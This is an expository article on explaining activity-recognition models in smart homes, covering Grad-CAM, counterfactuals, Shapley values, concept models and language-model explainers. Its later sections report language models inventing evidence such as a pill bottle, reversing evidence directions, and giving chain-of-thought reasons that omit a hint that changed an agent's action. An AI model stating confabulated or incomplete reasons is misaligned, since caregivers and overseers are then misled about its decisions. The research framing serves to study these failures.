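Grad-CAM produces a heat map instead of a score for every input. It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image or a signal and record where each filter responds. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the response maps of the last convolutional layer, weight each map by how strongly it affects the label, and add them up:

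map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ ), with αₖ = average over positions of ∂y/∂Aᵏ

Aᵏ is the response map of filter k, y is the label's score, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the resulting map shows only evidence for the label. The method requires one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The map is coarse because the last layer is small, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks Selvaraju and colleagues tested.

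With sensor data, what a Grad-CAM map can show depends on the network's filters. Huang distinguishes two kinds of network. In the first, the filters span all the sensors and slide along time. In the second, each sensor has its own filter. A map from the first kind can show that ten past eight mattered, but not whether the cabinet sensor or the tap sensor did. The network that Das and colleagues trained has no convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM would not work on it.

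### Counterfactuals: the nearest input with another output

A caregiver who receives a false alert may want to know what would have prevented it rather than see feature scores. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who learns that she was refused with an income of £30,000 and would have been accepted with £45,000. They had European data protection law in mind and wanted explanations that would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without following the model's internal logic.

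To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an input x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is small when the output is close to the desired output y′, and the second is small when x′ is close to the original input. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance d, Wachter and colleagues add up the changes to all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies. This measure favours changing only a few features.

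The choice of distance measure strongly affects which counterfactuals the method produces. One test used a small network that predicts law students' grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, coded as 0 or 1. With an ordinary squared distance, the counterfactuals included race values of 0.3 and −0.4. Restricting race to 0 or 1 then led to earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. A better distance measure, combined with the restriction on race, produced sensible counterfactuals, but some were disturbing. For example, one student would have had an average predicted score if her exam result were 33.5 and she "were 'white'". A counterfactual that changes race shows that the model's output depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether it does, because it describes only one of many ways to get a different output.

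In the flat, a useful counterfactual might be "If the cabinet had been open for two minutes instead of twenty seconds, the system would have logged a dose." The caregiver would learn that the system misses quick doses, and that her mother did nothing wrong. But the counterfactual only describes sensor readings, so the resident could also get a dose logged by holding the cabinet open for two minutes and taking nothing.

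Counterfactuals for sensor data can easily be impossible, because nothing in the formula rules out unrealistic changes. The smallest change that turns "cooking" into "take medicine" might have the cabinet open while nobody is in the kitchen, or put a woman who lives alone in two rooms in the same minute. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys counterfactual methods for time series and sorts them into six families, largely by how they search and how they keep the altered signal realistic. Native Guide, for example, finds the most similar recorded example with the other label and copies an informative stretch of it into the original. Every part of the result comes from a real recording, but the transitions between parts may be unrealistic.

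*Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (2026) instead adds a penalty to the search that grows as the altered signal moves further from the nearest real examples with the desired label. It stretches signals to line them up before comparing them, so a morning routine that starts ten minutes late still counts as similar. In *GenFacts*, Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model to produce the altered signals. They tested it on radar recordings of hand gestures and on handwritten letters. It beat earlier methods by 18.7% on plausibility and was the most interpretable in a study with people.

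*Multi-SpaCE* (2025) produces a range of counterfactuals for the same input, from those with the fewest changes to the most realistic. As the search favours fewer changes, it scatters them across sensors and the signals look less like real ones. The most realistic counterfactual for a missed dose may therefore replace half the morning, which a caregiver can't easily use. Realistic here means similar to past recordings, so such a method is unlikely to suggest something unusual, such as the pills being in the resident's handbag.

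### What stands in for a missing reading

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline, because the model's output for it is near zero and it contains no objects. For time series, developers usually use a series of zeros, which *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) describes as the default in most explanation frameworks.

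A reading of zero from a home sensor is informative because it means that nothing moved or that a door was shut. Integrated gradients multiplies each score by the difference between the reading and the baseline, so with a baseline of zero, a cabinet that stayed shut always scores zero. Shapley values computed against zeros have the same defect, since replacing a zero with a zero changes nothing. The caregiver could therefore never get the explanation "because the cabinet stayed shut" from either method, even if the network relied heavily on that reading.

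Zeros are also not neutral, because the flat produces a grid with no movement when the resident is asleep or out. If the network gives "sleep" a probability of 0.9 for an empty grid and 0.92 for last night, the scores for last night must sum to 0.02, and the explanation would make it look as if hardly anything had mattered.

Other baselines also have problems. Averaging sensor readings can produce impossible values, such as a door that is 8% open. Readings from other mornings are real, but the developer has to choose which mornings. A late breakfast might get the highest score against the resident's usual morning, while the shut cabinet would get it against only those mornings when the system logged a dose. The caregiver probably has the second comparison in mind. No baseline suits every question, so an explanation should include its baseline. A baseline also can't reveal a flat battery,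 because if the software has carried "closed" forward from a dead sensor, the network receives the same grid as it would from a cabinet that really was shut.

Integrated gradients has another problem with time series. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that the path from a zero baseline scales the whole recording up at once, so the method never tests what happens when one stretch is missing and the rest is intact. The scaled signals may also resemble nothing in the training data. For example, a motion sensor is either off (0) or on (1), but the path includes values such as 0.4.

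Jang and colleagues' remedy is to hold some stretches of the recording at their real values while fading in the others, and to average the results over many random choices of stretches. They tested it on hospital records by removing the 50 top-scoring points one by one and adding up the changes in the output. Their method scored 0.366, ordinary integrated gradients (2017) scored 0.342, and three newer methods scored 0.204 or less. Jang and colleagues devised the test themselves, and their method's lead over integrated gradients is about the size of the reported uncertainty. The stronger finding is that integrated gradients scored well above the three newer methods on this test.

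Feature scores also depend on what counts as a feature. With 990 cells, each feature is a sensor at a particular time, such as "the cabinet at 8:12", rather than the sensor as a whole. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* gives each sensor the average of its scores over time. This can hide a sensor's importance when its positive and negative scores cancel out. For example, if the cabinet opening counts for "take medicine" and staying open counts equally against it, the average is zero. Huang argues that score maps in general tend to explain too little about noisy, time-dependent data. His alternative includes grouping stretches of signal with similar shapes and describing their sequence with a Markov chain, a table of how often one group follows another.

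### Sensors that report the same thing

Several sensors respond when the resident cooks, and Shapley values split the credit among them. Suppose three motion sensors cover the kitchen, and a signal from any one of them raises the probability of "cooking" by 0.3, with no extra increase from the others. Each gets a Shapley value of 0.1. A thermostat with a value of 0.15 then ranks first, although kitchen movement as a whole mattered twice as much. A vendor could lower a sensor's rank by installing another one beside it. Adding up the scores of related sensors before ranking avoids this, but someone has to decide which sensors are related.

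Credit is harder to assign when the network uses only one of two sensors that always agree. Lundberg and Lee define the scores by inferring unknown readings from known ones. Either sensor then reveals the other's reading, so the two split the credit equally. In practice, programs often fill in unknown readings as if the sensors were independent, which correctly gives the unused sensor no credit. This shortcut is better for a developer who needs to know which sensor's battery the label depends on, but it also runs the network on combinations that never happen, such as one sensor detecting movement in a corner while the other detects none.

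Correlation distorts global methods too. In permutation importance, the simplest of these methods, a developer shuffles one sensor's readings among all the recorded activities, reruns the model and measures how much its accuracy falls.

importance of sensor j = accuracy on the real records − accuracy after shuffling sensor j

A council could use this method to learn which sensors its medicine alerts depend on overall. But if two sensors duplicate each other and the model can rely on either, shuffling one sensor's readings barely reduces accuracy. Both sensors then seem unnecessary, even though removing both would make the alerts less accurate.

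### Four methods in one home

Das and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, Anchors and their own variant, LIME+, on CASAS Milan, a widely used set of recordings from a real home. They divided the recordings into 3,298 activities and used the four methods to explain their network's labels. The network reached an average F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean no missed activities and no false labels.

LIME often picked the same sensor for several minutes in a row, which motivated LIME+. When the predicted activity was a bath, for example, sensors in the bathroom and the closet contributed minute after minute, but LIME's few top cells couldn't show that. LIME+ reports how long a sensor mattered, as in "movement in the TV room for six minutes".

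Each method passed three features to a template, which turned them into a sentence. This makes the explanation readable but loses some of the theoretical guarantees. Three Shapley values out of 990 no longer add up to the model's output, and when an anchor had more than three conditions, the program kept only the first three, which may not be enough to guarantee the label.

On a desktop computer, LIME took about 6 seconds to explain one activity, SHAP took 695 seconds and Anchors took 739. At SHAP's speed, explaining every half-hour window would have taken that computer more than nine hours a day. Faster hardware will have cut these times since 2021, but SHAP and Anchors took more than a hundred times as long as LIME largely because they run the network more often.

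Das and colleagues rated 92% of SHAP's explanations "accurate", compared with 87% for Anchors and 64% for LIME. For each activity, they listed the sensors near the place where it happens, and they counted an explanation as accurate if at least one of its three features came from that list. This test measures plausibility. They state that it shows whether an explanation is sensible or credible, not whether it captures the network's inner workings.

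The test is also easy to pass for some labels. The list for "take medicine" has eight of the home's 33 sensors, so three different sensors picked at random would pass 58% of the time. All seven sensors on the list for "cook" are also on the medicine list. If the network mistook cooking for taking medicine because of movement by the stove, the explanation would still count as accurate.

The test can also fail good explanations. Anchors explained one "sleep" label by a lack of movement in the living room, near the pantry and in the hallway. Das and colleagues counted this as inaccurate because it names no bedroom sensor. But a lack of movement around the home is reasonable evidence of sleep, and the network may well have used it. LIME explained another "sleep" label by low temperatures near the kitchen and bathroom. A network could learn to rely on this, odd as it sounds, because homes cool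 down at night. To find out what a network relies on, a researcher would have to test the network itself, or plant a known cause in artificial data, as *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) does.

Explanations from SHAP and Anchors cited both movement and its absence, while those from LIME and LIME+ cited only movement. The baseline problem may account for this difference. Das and colleagues do not give a reason, but a method that treats "off" as "missing" would cite only movement.

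They then recruited 144 people online to play the part of a remote caregiver for Pat, an older person with dementia. For each activity, participants saw five statements: four explanations, one from each method, and the bare label, such as "The activity is 'bathing'". They preferred one of the explanations for 84.3% of activities and the bare label for 15.7%. The figure for explanations is only slightly above the 80% expected if people had chosen at random, though Das and colleagues call this a strong preference.

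The ratings are better evidence that people wanted reasons. Participants rated the bare label a significantly worse justification than any of the explanations, and SHAP and Anchors made them more confident that the home could track Pat. But when participants rated whether the home had identified the activity correctly, the bare label scored as well as SHAP, and both scored significantly higher than LIME and LIME+.

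Participants saw only the 93 activities for which all four explanations had passed the plausibility test, and the network had labelled all of them correctly. The study therefore cannot show how caregivers react to an implausible explanation or a wrong label, although a caregiver who receives a false alert may see both.

Das and colleagues regard the doubts that LIME's explanations raised among participants as harmful, because the network's labels were right. One of these explanations gave thermostat readings near the kitchen and the bathroom as the reason for "cooking". If the explanation was wrong about how the network worked, the doubts were a mistake. But if the network did use the temperature near the bathroom to recognise cooking, the participants had good reason to doubt it, because it might make mistakes in hot weather.

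## Recognition models designed to give their own explanations

LIME suggested that the network Das and colleagues trained recognised cooking by the temperature near the bathroom. If a model is interpretable by design, there should be no doubt about whether it really uses such a cue.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that models designed to give their own explanations should replace black boxes with post hoc explanations wherever the stakes are high. A post hoc explanation simplifies the model, so the two will disagree on some inputs, and a reader can't tell which ones. If they never disagreed, the explanation could replace the model. A single missed-dose alert may not be a high-stakes decision, but a council makes one when it uses months of activity labels to judge whether someone can still live alone.

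The argument is easiest to apply when the inputs already mean something to people, like the income on a loan form. Acceleration readings from a watch's three axes are hard to interpret directly, so designers of activity recognition models have tried to add a readable stage between the signals and the label. The explanation is faithful by construction only if the model computes the label from that stage.

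### Named events and learned examples

Data from door and motion sensors is already partly readable. In *Explainable Activity Recognition over Interpretable Models*, Bettini, Civitarese and Fiori applied an interpretable classifier to semantic states, which are events with a plain name, a start and an end, such as "fridge door open from 11:02:10 to 11:02:25". Kundu and colleagues describe related systems that learn logical rules about the order of movements, or check a sensor log against formulas that specify which events should follow others. Explanations from these models can be entirely faithful to how the models work. The drawbacks are the modelling work and, in Kundu and colleagues' view, a weaker ability to handle complicated timing.

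*DeXAR* (Arrotta, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022) keeps the semantic states but gives them to a neural network. The system draws each window of sensor data as an image in which each row is a state, each column is a second, and white marks when the state holds. A separate block shows which activities the resident has just finished. In one 16-second example, the dining room row is white for 12 seconds and the kitchen row for the last four. The earlier activities are setting the table and eating, and the correct label is "clearing table".

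DeXAR can explain such labels with post hoc methods, including LIME and Grad-CAM, but one version uses prototypes. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it, turns each window's image into a short code. The model also learns a set of prototype codes that represent typical cases, and it labels a new window by its similarity to them. For example, it might label a morning in the flat "take medicine" because the morning's code is closest to that of a typical medicine morning. That explanation is faithful by construction, since the model used this similarity to choose the label.

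However, the similarity of two codes does not show which events the two mornings share. DeXAR therefore adds a heat map and a sentence afterwards, but these can lose information. In *X-CHAR*, Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues (2023) tried DeXAR with post hoc heat maps on recordings of nurses. In one case, the sentence omitted a key action because its score fell just below a fixed threshold. In another, the heat map suggested that the order of the actions mattered, but the sentence didn't mention order.

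Classifying short windows can also produce too many explanations. If a resident spends 90 minutes making lasagne and the system outputs a label every 30 seconds, the caregiver could receive 180 explanations of "cooking". Arrotta, Civitarese and colleagues, in *Explaining Human Activities Instances Using Deep Learning Classifiers*, group neighbouring windows with the same label and merge their heat maps, keeping the highest score that each state reached at each second. The merged explanation is easier to read, but it doesn't correspond to any single decision, because the network never classified the 90 minutes as a whole.

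The prototype method was the most effective in both studies' user tests, the later of which had 121 participants. These results are evidence of what people find convincing, but they don't measure how much distortion the added sentence introduces.

### Simple actions first, then the activity

X-CHAR handles activities that consist of several steps. For example, using the toilet, flushing and washing one's hands is a hygienic visit to the bathroom, and the same visit without the handwashing is not. Jeyakumar and colleagues call the simple actions concepts. Their model works in four steps:

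1. Convolutional layers find patterns in each sensor's signal, and then patterns across sensors.
2. A recurrent network gives every concept a probability at every time step.
3. A classifier takes this table of probabilities, and nothing else, and outputs the complex activity.
4. A decoder turns the same table into the most probable sequence of concepts, which the user sees.

Labelling is the main expense of such a model. Somebody has to record which actions took place, and marking when each one started and stopped is slow and error-prone. X-CHAR needs only their order. It uses a training method called connectionist temporal classification, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways a sequence could be spread over the recording:

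p(C | X) = Σₐ Πₜ pₜ(aₜ | X)

Here X is the recording, C is the sequence of concepts, a is one way of assigning a concept or a blank to each time step, and pₜ is the probability at step t. Suppose someone has noted "cabinet, tap" for a recording with three steps, and the network outputs these probabilities:

| Step | Cabinet | Tap | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
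| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Merging repeats and removing blanks turns five assignments into "cabinet, tap". Cabinet-cabinet-tap and cabinet-tap-tap each have a probability of 0.256, cabinet-blank-tap has 0.128, and blank-cabinet-tap and cabinet-tap-blank each have 0.032. The total is 0.704, and training adjusts the network to raise it without anyone having to label when the tap was turned on.

X-CHAR also gives a counterfactual. It searches the training recordings for the most similar concept sequence with a different label, counting how many actions one would have to insert, delete, replace or swap. For example, the nurse sequence "oral care, clean patient, check blood glucose" counts as unsanitary. Swapping the last two actions gives "oral care, check blood glucose, clean patient", which counts as ordinary patient cleaning, so the nurse can see what to do differently.

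In X-CHAR, only the table of probabilities is faithful by construction. The decoder produces its sequence separately, and the counterfactual comes from someone else's recording. X-CHAR does not edit the table and rerun the classifier, so the counterfactual doesn't establish that the swap it describes would have changed this label.

In surveys with 75 participants, Jeyakumar and colleagues found that people choosing between X-CHAR's explanation and one drawn on the raw signal preferred X-CHAR's 72% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset.

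### What the names of the actions leave out

Suppose two mornings in the flat both decode to "open cabinet, run tap, close cabinet". On one, the model gave "open cabinet" a probability of 0.95. On the other, it gave 0.7, with 0.3 for "open fridge". The caregiver sees the same three actions, but the classifier receives different numbers and may output different labels. Researchers call this leakage because the scores carry information that is missing from the concept names. Training both stages together makes leakage easier, because it also adjusts the concept scores to reduce errors in the final label.

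X-CHAR's results don't rule out leakage. It was tested on Opportunity, a set of recordings of people wearing motion sensors while they make coffee, prepare a sandwich or clean up. X-CHAR got only 67% of the concepts right, and its decoded sequences needed 1.54 corrections on average, yet it recognised the complex activities with an F1 score of 0.836. Perhaps the classifier tolerates mistakes, since it could still recognise sandwich-making if the model missed someone opening a drawer. It may also be using information that isn't in the explanation the caregiver sees.

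A version whose two stages were trained separately scored 0.796. Its concept accuracy was also lower, at 60%, so the drop doesn't prove that leakage was helping X-CHAR. Jeyakumar and colleagues also checked their test recordings and found no two with the same explanation and different labels. This is reassuring for the nurse recordings, which contain only 16 intended sequences and repeat them often. It is weaker evidence for Opportunity, where 17 possible actions can form long sequences that may rarely repeat exactly. A designer could rule leakage out by giving the classifier only the decoded sequence, but then every decoding mistake would reach the final label.

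Labelling also appears to take less work in these experiments than it would in a home. Jeyakumar and colleagues made the nurse dataset by joining labelled clips of six actions in set orders, and built a restaurant dataset from sound clips in the same way, so they knew every sequence in advance. In the flat, somebody would have to watch the resident or ask her to write down what she did. Three different actions out of six can be arranged in 120 ways, and Jeyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that collecting examples of every combination is impractical.

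Some newer models avoid naming actions. *MoPFormer* cuts the signals from wearable sensors into short segments and assigns each one to a learned "motion primitive". This needs no action labels, but an explanation based on, say, primitive 41 is useless until someone works out what movement it represents. *PCBEAR* uses sequences of human poses as its concepts, which people can recognise by looking. It uses video, though, and many older people would find a camera at home intrusive.

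### A graph with a separate explainer

The order of events also matters for ambient sensors. A person who walks through the hall to the front door is probably going out, while the reverse order suggests they have probably just come in. *GNN-XAR* (Fiori, Mor and colleagues, 2025) preserves this order by turning each six-minute window into a graph. Each door opening, door closing and period of movement becomes a node, and movement nodes include the duration. Arrows link earlier events to later ones and record the time between them. An extra node for each sensor collects the information from that sensor's events.

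A graph neural network passes information along the arrows in two rounds, joins the values of the collecting nodes into one long list of numbers and computes the label from it. A separate program, GNNExplainer, then looks for the part of the graph that would give nearly the same prediction alone. A template turns that part into a sentence, for example that the system predicted a meal because Bob was near the fridge and then opened it multiple times.

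Kundu and colleagues class GNN-XAR as intrinsically explainable, but Fiori and colleagues call its explainer post hoc. The graph guarantees that the events in the sentence were part of the input, in that order. Like LIME, the explainer only estimates whether those events led to the prediction. GNNExplainer gives different results on different runs, so Fiori and colleagues average several. They also rescale the arrows' scores to make them comparable with the nodes' scores, group the scores to decide which count as important, and describe the longest path through what remains. Changing any of these choices could change the sentence even if the network stayed the same.

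The sentence can also mislead when the network's classification is correct. In one home, several bedroom sensors may react when a sleeper turns over. Fiori and colleagues suspect that their template, which describes a path from sensor to sensor, then makes the person seem to be walking about. The explainer also omits how long each movement lasted, although the network has this information, so the caregiver could not learn from the sentence that a cabinet was open too briefly to count.

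GNN-XAR had an average F1 score of 0.81 on CASAS Milan, the home that Das and colleagues also used, and 0.92 on a similar home called Aruba. A version of DeXAR that used LIME and ignored earlier activities scored 0.77 and 0.90. The largest gain in Milan was for leaving home, from 0.46 to 0.74, which fits the idea that order was the missing information. Fiori and colleagues dropped the rarest activities from the Milan data, including morning and evening medication, so the model they tested there could not have reported a dose to the caregiver.

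### A video of what the model recognised

De Silva, Wickramanayake and colleagues (2025), in *SEZ-HARN*, explain a label with an animated stick figure. Their system uses motion sensors on the body and can recognise activities for which it has no training recordings. For most of their datasets they collected ten public videos of each activity, from sites such as YouTube. A video network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the average over the clips, vₖ, represents activity k. Another network turns the sensor recording into a list f of the same length. The label is the activity with the highest score

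βₖ = f · vₖ / ‖vₖ‖

which measures how far f points in the direction of vₖ. A decoder then turns f into the moving figure.

These scores are faithful by construction, but the video is not, because the label doesn't depend on it. Deleting the decoder after training would leave every label the same. De Silva and colleagues trained the decoder to reproduce the movements of people in the collected videos, so the figure shows at best what the activity typically looks like, not the wearer's own movements.

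To test whether each generated video at least agrees with the predicted label, they found the most similar training video and checked whether that training video belonged to the same broad group as the predicted activity, such as walking or sports.

| Dataset | Agreement when the label was right | Agreement when the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PAMAP2 | 87.8% | 73.3% |
| DaLiAc | 95.8% | 50.2% |
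| MHEALTH | 92.3% | 66.6% |
| UTD-MHAD | 57.1% | 31.4% |

When the label is wrong, the video often shows something else, which an attentive caregiver might take as a warning. On PAMAP2 and MHEALTH, though, the video would match the wrong label more often than not, making the label look better supported than it is. De Silva and colleagues also asked 53 volunteers to identify the group shown in each of 13 videos. They mostly succeeded, except with house chores, the group that would matter most in the flat. Kundu and colleagues warn that generated explanations in general are hard to check against the model's reasoning.

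### Measured differences in accuracy

People often assume that a model has to give up accuracy to be interpretable. Experiments with SEZ-HARN in 2025 and X-CHAR in 2023 compared explainable models with black boxes. The SEZ-HARN experiments compared it with TEZARNet, the strongest earlier model, using average accuracy on activities absent from training. The X-CHAR experiments compared it with the same network without the concept layer, using F1 scores.

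| Model and dataset | Explainable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| SEZ-HARN, PAMAP2 | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| SEZ-HARN, DaLiAc | 76.4% | 76.1% |
| SEZ-HARN, UTD-MHAD | 32.5% | 32.6% |
| SEZ-HARN, MHEALTH | 46.7% | 40.4% |
| X-CHAR, nurses | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| X-CHAR, Opportunity | 0.836 | 0.838 |
| X-CHAR, restaurant | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The biggest loss is about three percentage points, and on MHEALTH the explainable model is six points ahead. These gaps are not due only to the explanation, because SEZ-HARN and TEZARNet also choose labels in different ways. Providing an explanation should reduce performance only slightly anyway, because the decision doesn't have to pass through the video. GNN-XAR's scores don't measure this effect, since Fiori and colleagues compared it only with another explainable system.

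X-CHAR is the better test of Rudin's position, because its decision passes through the concepts. Jeyakumar and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is a myth that comes from comparing deep networks with decision trees and linear models. But they also tested an older concept model that records only whether each action occurred, not its order or repetition. It scored between 0.045 and 0.085 below the network with no concept layer. The two models also differ in other ways, but a layer that discards the order of events is bound to struggle with activities defined by that order.

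The nurse and restaurant results also come from recordings in which the listed actions completely determine the label, so a concept layer would lose little of the information needed to predict it. Activities in a home are less likely to fit a fixed list. If the resident starts keeping her pills in a box on the kitchen table and nobody has added "open pill box" to the list of concepts, the model cannot represent her opening it each morning. A black box trained on the same recordings might still detect the dose from other clues, but the caregiver would again need LIME to explain the prediction.

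## Language models that explain sensor decisions and their own actions

DeXAR and GNN-XAR use templates to turn a model's evidence into sentences, but templates are rigid, and developers have to extend them for every new sensor or activity. Language models can write fluent explanations without that work. Developers use them to put into words the evidence behind another model's activity labels, or to run the home directly, in which case the language model's own stated reasons are the explanation.

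### Putting sensor evidence into words

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2025) presents two explanation systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One, LLMe2e, uses a single prompt to recognise an activity and explain it. Like DeXAR, it works from semantic states, such as "the stove is on", within a short time window. The prompt contains a description of the home, a list of possible activities and instructions to reason step by step, label the activity and write a short explanation for non-experts. LLMe2e needs no training recordings because it relies on what GPT-4o has already learned about how people behave at home.

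The other system, LLMExplainer, relies on DeXAR for recognition. It receives DeXAR's label and the events that DeXAR's heat map marks as important, and rewords them as an explanation.

| Weighted F1 score | DeXAR | LLMe2e |
|---|---|---|
| MARBLE, all activities | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| MARBLE, taking medicines only | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| UCI ADL, Home A | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| UCI ADL, Home B | 0.72 | 0.75 |

A system with no training recordings came close to one that had them, but both datasets come from homes with sensors on things like chairs, drawers and appliances. When Fiori and colleagues tried LLMe2e on CASAS Milan, which has mostly motion sensors, it labelled a window of desk work as "kitchen activity" because the resident had also passed the fridge and the stove. They concluded that language models might not be worth the money in such homes. At the prices they paid, running LLMe2e continuously would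 have cost about $230 a day, though prices have fallen since.

They then recruited 366 people online and kept the 247 who passed attention checks. In two surveys, participants rated three explanations of the same label from 1 to 5. LLMExplainer scored best in both, LLMe2e came slightly behind, and DeXAR's template came last. LLMExplainer and the template used the same evidence, so the difference in their scores came from the wording. The surveys included only correct labels, so they didn't test whether better wording also makes people accept wrong ones. Only 4% of the participants were over 50, an age group that includes many people who look after an ageing parent.

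### A pill bottle that no sensor detected

Fiori and colleagues also show how the systems explain wrong labels. In one example, a person was watching television and DeXAR labelled the window "taking medicines". Its template gave repeated hand gestures and presence in the dining room as the reasons. A caregiver could see that this evidence was weak, since people move their hands in dining rooms for many reasons.

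LLMExplainer received the same label and evidence. It added that the person was probably handling something, "such as a medicine bottle or a pill". No sensor had detected either, and the smartwatch data only distinguished moving hands from still ones. LLMExplainer also described the dining room as a place where people often take their medication, and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the label.

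In the flat, a false "take medicine" label would stop the medicine rule from alerting the caregiver. If she opened the log, she would read about a pill bottle, which could make the label seem correct.

The prompt instructed GPT-4o not to "add inferences that are not directly supported by data". But it also presented the label as settled and required an answer of the form "I predicted the activity … because the subject …". That format leaves no room to say that the evidence for the label is weak, which may be why the model guessed. In another example, someone was preparing a hot meal, and DeXAR again predicted "taking medicines". The evidence was a seat in the living room and a television that was on. LLMExplainer explained that a television often indicates a relaxed environment in which someone might take their medicines, inventing a connection between the evidence and the label but no new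 object.

LLMe2e mislabelled the same two windows, but its explanations were shorter and less persuasive. Fiori and colleagues suggest several remedies for LLMExplainer, including stricter instructions and access to the whole window of sensor events. In the flat, the whole window might show that the medicine cabinet had stayed shut. They also suggest having a second language model check each claim against the data.

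### How often the wording contradicts the evidence

Three examples can't show how common such errors are, but Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured their frequency in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. The study covered decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admission. The researchers gave five language models the three largest SHAP scores behind each unfavourable decision and asked them to explain it to the person concerned. Another model then extracted the claims from each explanation, and software compared them with the original scores.

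| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of influence correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% |

The models copied feature values much more accurately than they reported whether those values had counted for or against the person. In 86% of the direction errors, the model gave a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. For a third of the students, all three features counted towards passing, but two of the models presented favourable features as risks. For example, they described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) describes a similar loan case in which three of the four checkable claims reversed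 the evidence.

These errors also affect some people more than others. In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so the model got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding each person's sex from the model would not have fixed this, because the errors came from the work experience. In a home, a resident with unusual habits might get more false explanations for the same reason.

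Stronger models make far fewer of these errors, but a household may prefer a small model that can run at home, so that sensor data stays there. In *Knowledge Graph-Guided Temporal Behavior Interpretation with a Local LLM Agent*, Hu, Chen and Wang (2026) used a model with half a billion parameters to describe changes in the routine of someone living alone. The model matched the reference description in 3 of 11 five-day windows when given plain daily summaries, and in 9 of 11 when given structured evidence about trends and the person's usual behaviour. The structured evidence already included a description of the change, computed by ordinary software, so part of the language model's task was to repeat it correctly.

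*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) implements a check similar to the one Fiori and colleagues proposed. A second model extracts each feature's value, direction and rank from the explanation, compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. This can catch a reversed direction, but to catch the pill bottle claim, it would also have to flag claims that match nothing in the table. Neither check would catch a wrong label if the explanation accurately described the evidence for it.

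### Whether readers notice a wrong label

Fiori and colleagues name over-reliance as the main risk but did not measure it. Nobody seems to have tested for over-reliance among caregivers given natural-language explanations of sensor data, so the closest evidence comes from other tasks.

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. When their first decision was right and the advice was wrong, participants who saw no explanation kept their decision 57% of the time. The figure was 29% for participants with a dashboard of explanations, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals, and 11% for those with a language model that discussed the same kinds of explanation. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the difference, since participants with the language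 model spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for those without explanations.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested a possible remedy in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. Participants judged a language model's answers to hard exam questions, and half of those answers were wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
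|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

With 25 people per group and four wrong answers each, the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The arguments for and against are still worth trying in a home. For example, "His hands were moving in the dining room, but he did not go near the medicine drawer" would give a caregiver a reason to doubt the label.

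*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) studied forecasts of a household's electricity use, which is closer to pervasive computing. Explanations in words did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks, and they made unreliable forecasts harder to spot. But language models stood in for human readers, so the experiment can't establish how people would react.

### When the language model runs the home

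Amazon's Alexa+ and Google's Gemini for Home use language models to control household devices, and Home Assistant lets users connect a language model to its voice assistant. Research prototypes give the model more discretion. For example, *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) tested whether a system called IoTGPT could still meet people's preferences when the devices changed, such as from an air conditioner to a fan.

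Software can show the rule that turned on a fan, but if a language model made the choice, there may be no such rule, and the main explanation available is the text the model produces. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. It can leave out things that influenced the model, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached its decision. Users often don't see the full text. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what seem to be summaries of it.

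### Testing stated reasons with hints

Researchers test a model's stated reasons by adding a hint to the input and checking whether the hint changes the output and whether it appears in the reasoning. Suppose an agent in the flat decides each morning whether to message the caregiver. On a morning with no recorded dose, it sends a message. A tester then adds an email in which the caregiver complains about too many alerts, and reruns the same morning several times to rule out chance. If the agent now sends no message and its only stated reason is that the resident often sleeps late, its explanation leaves out the email that changed its action.

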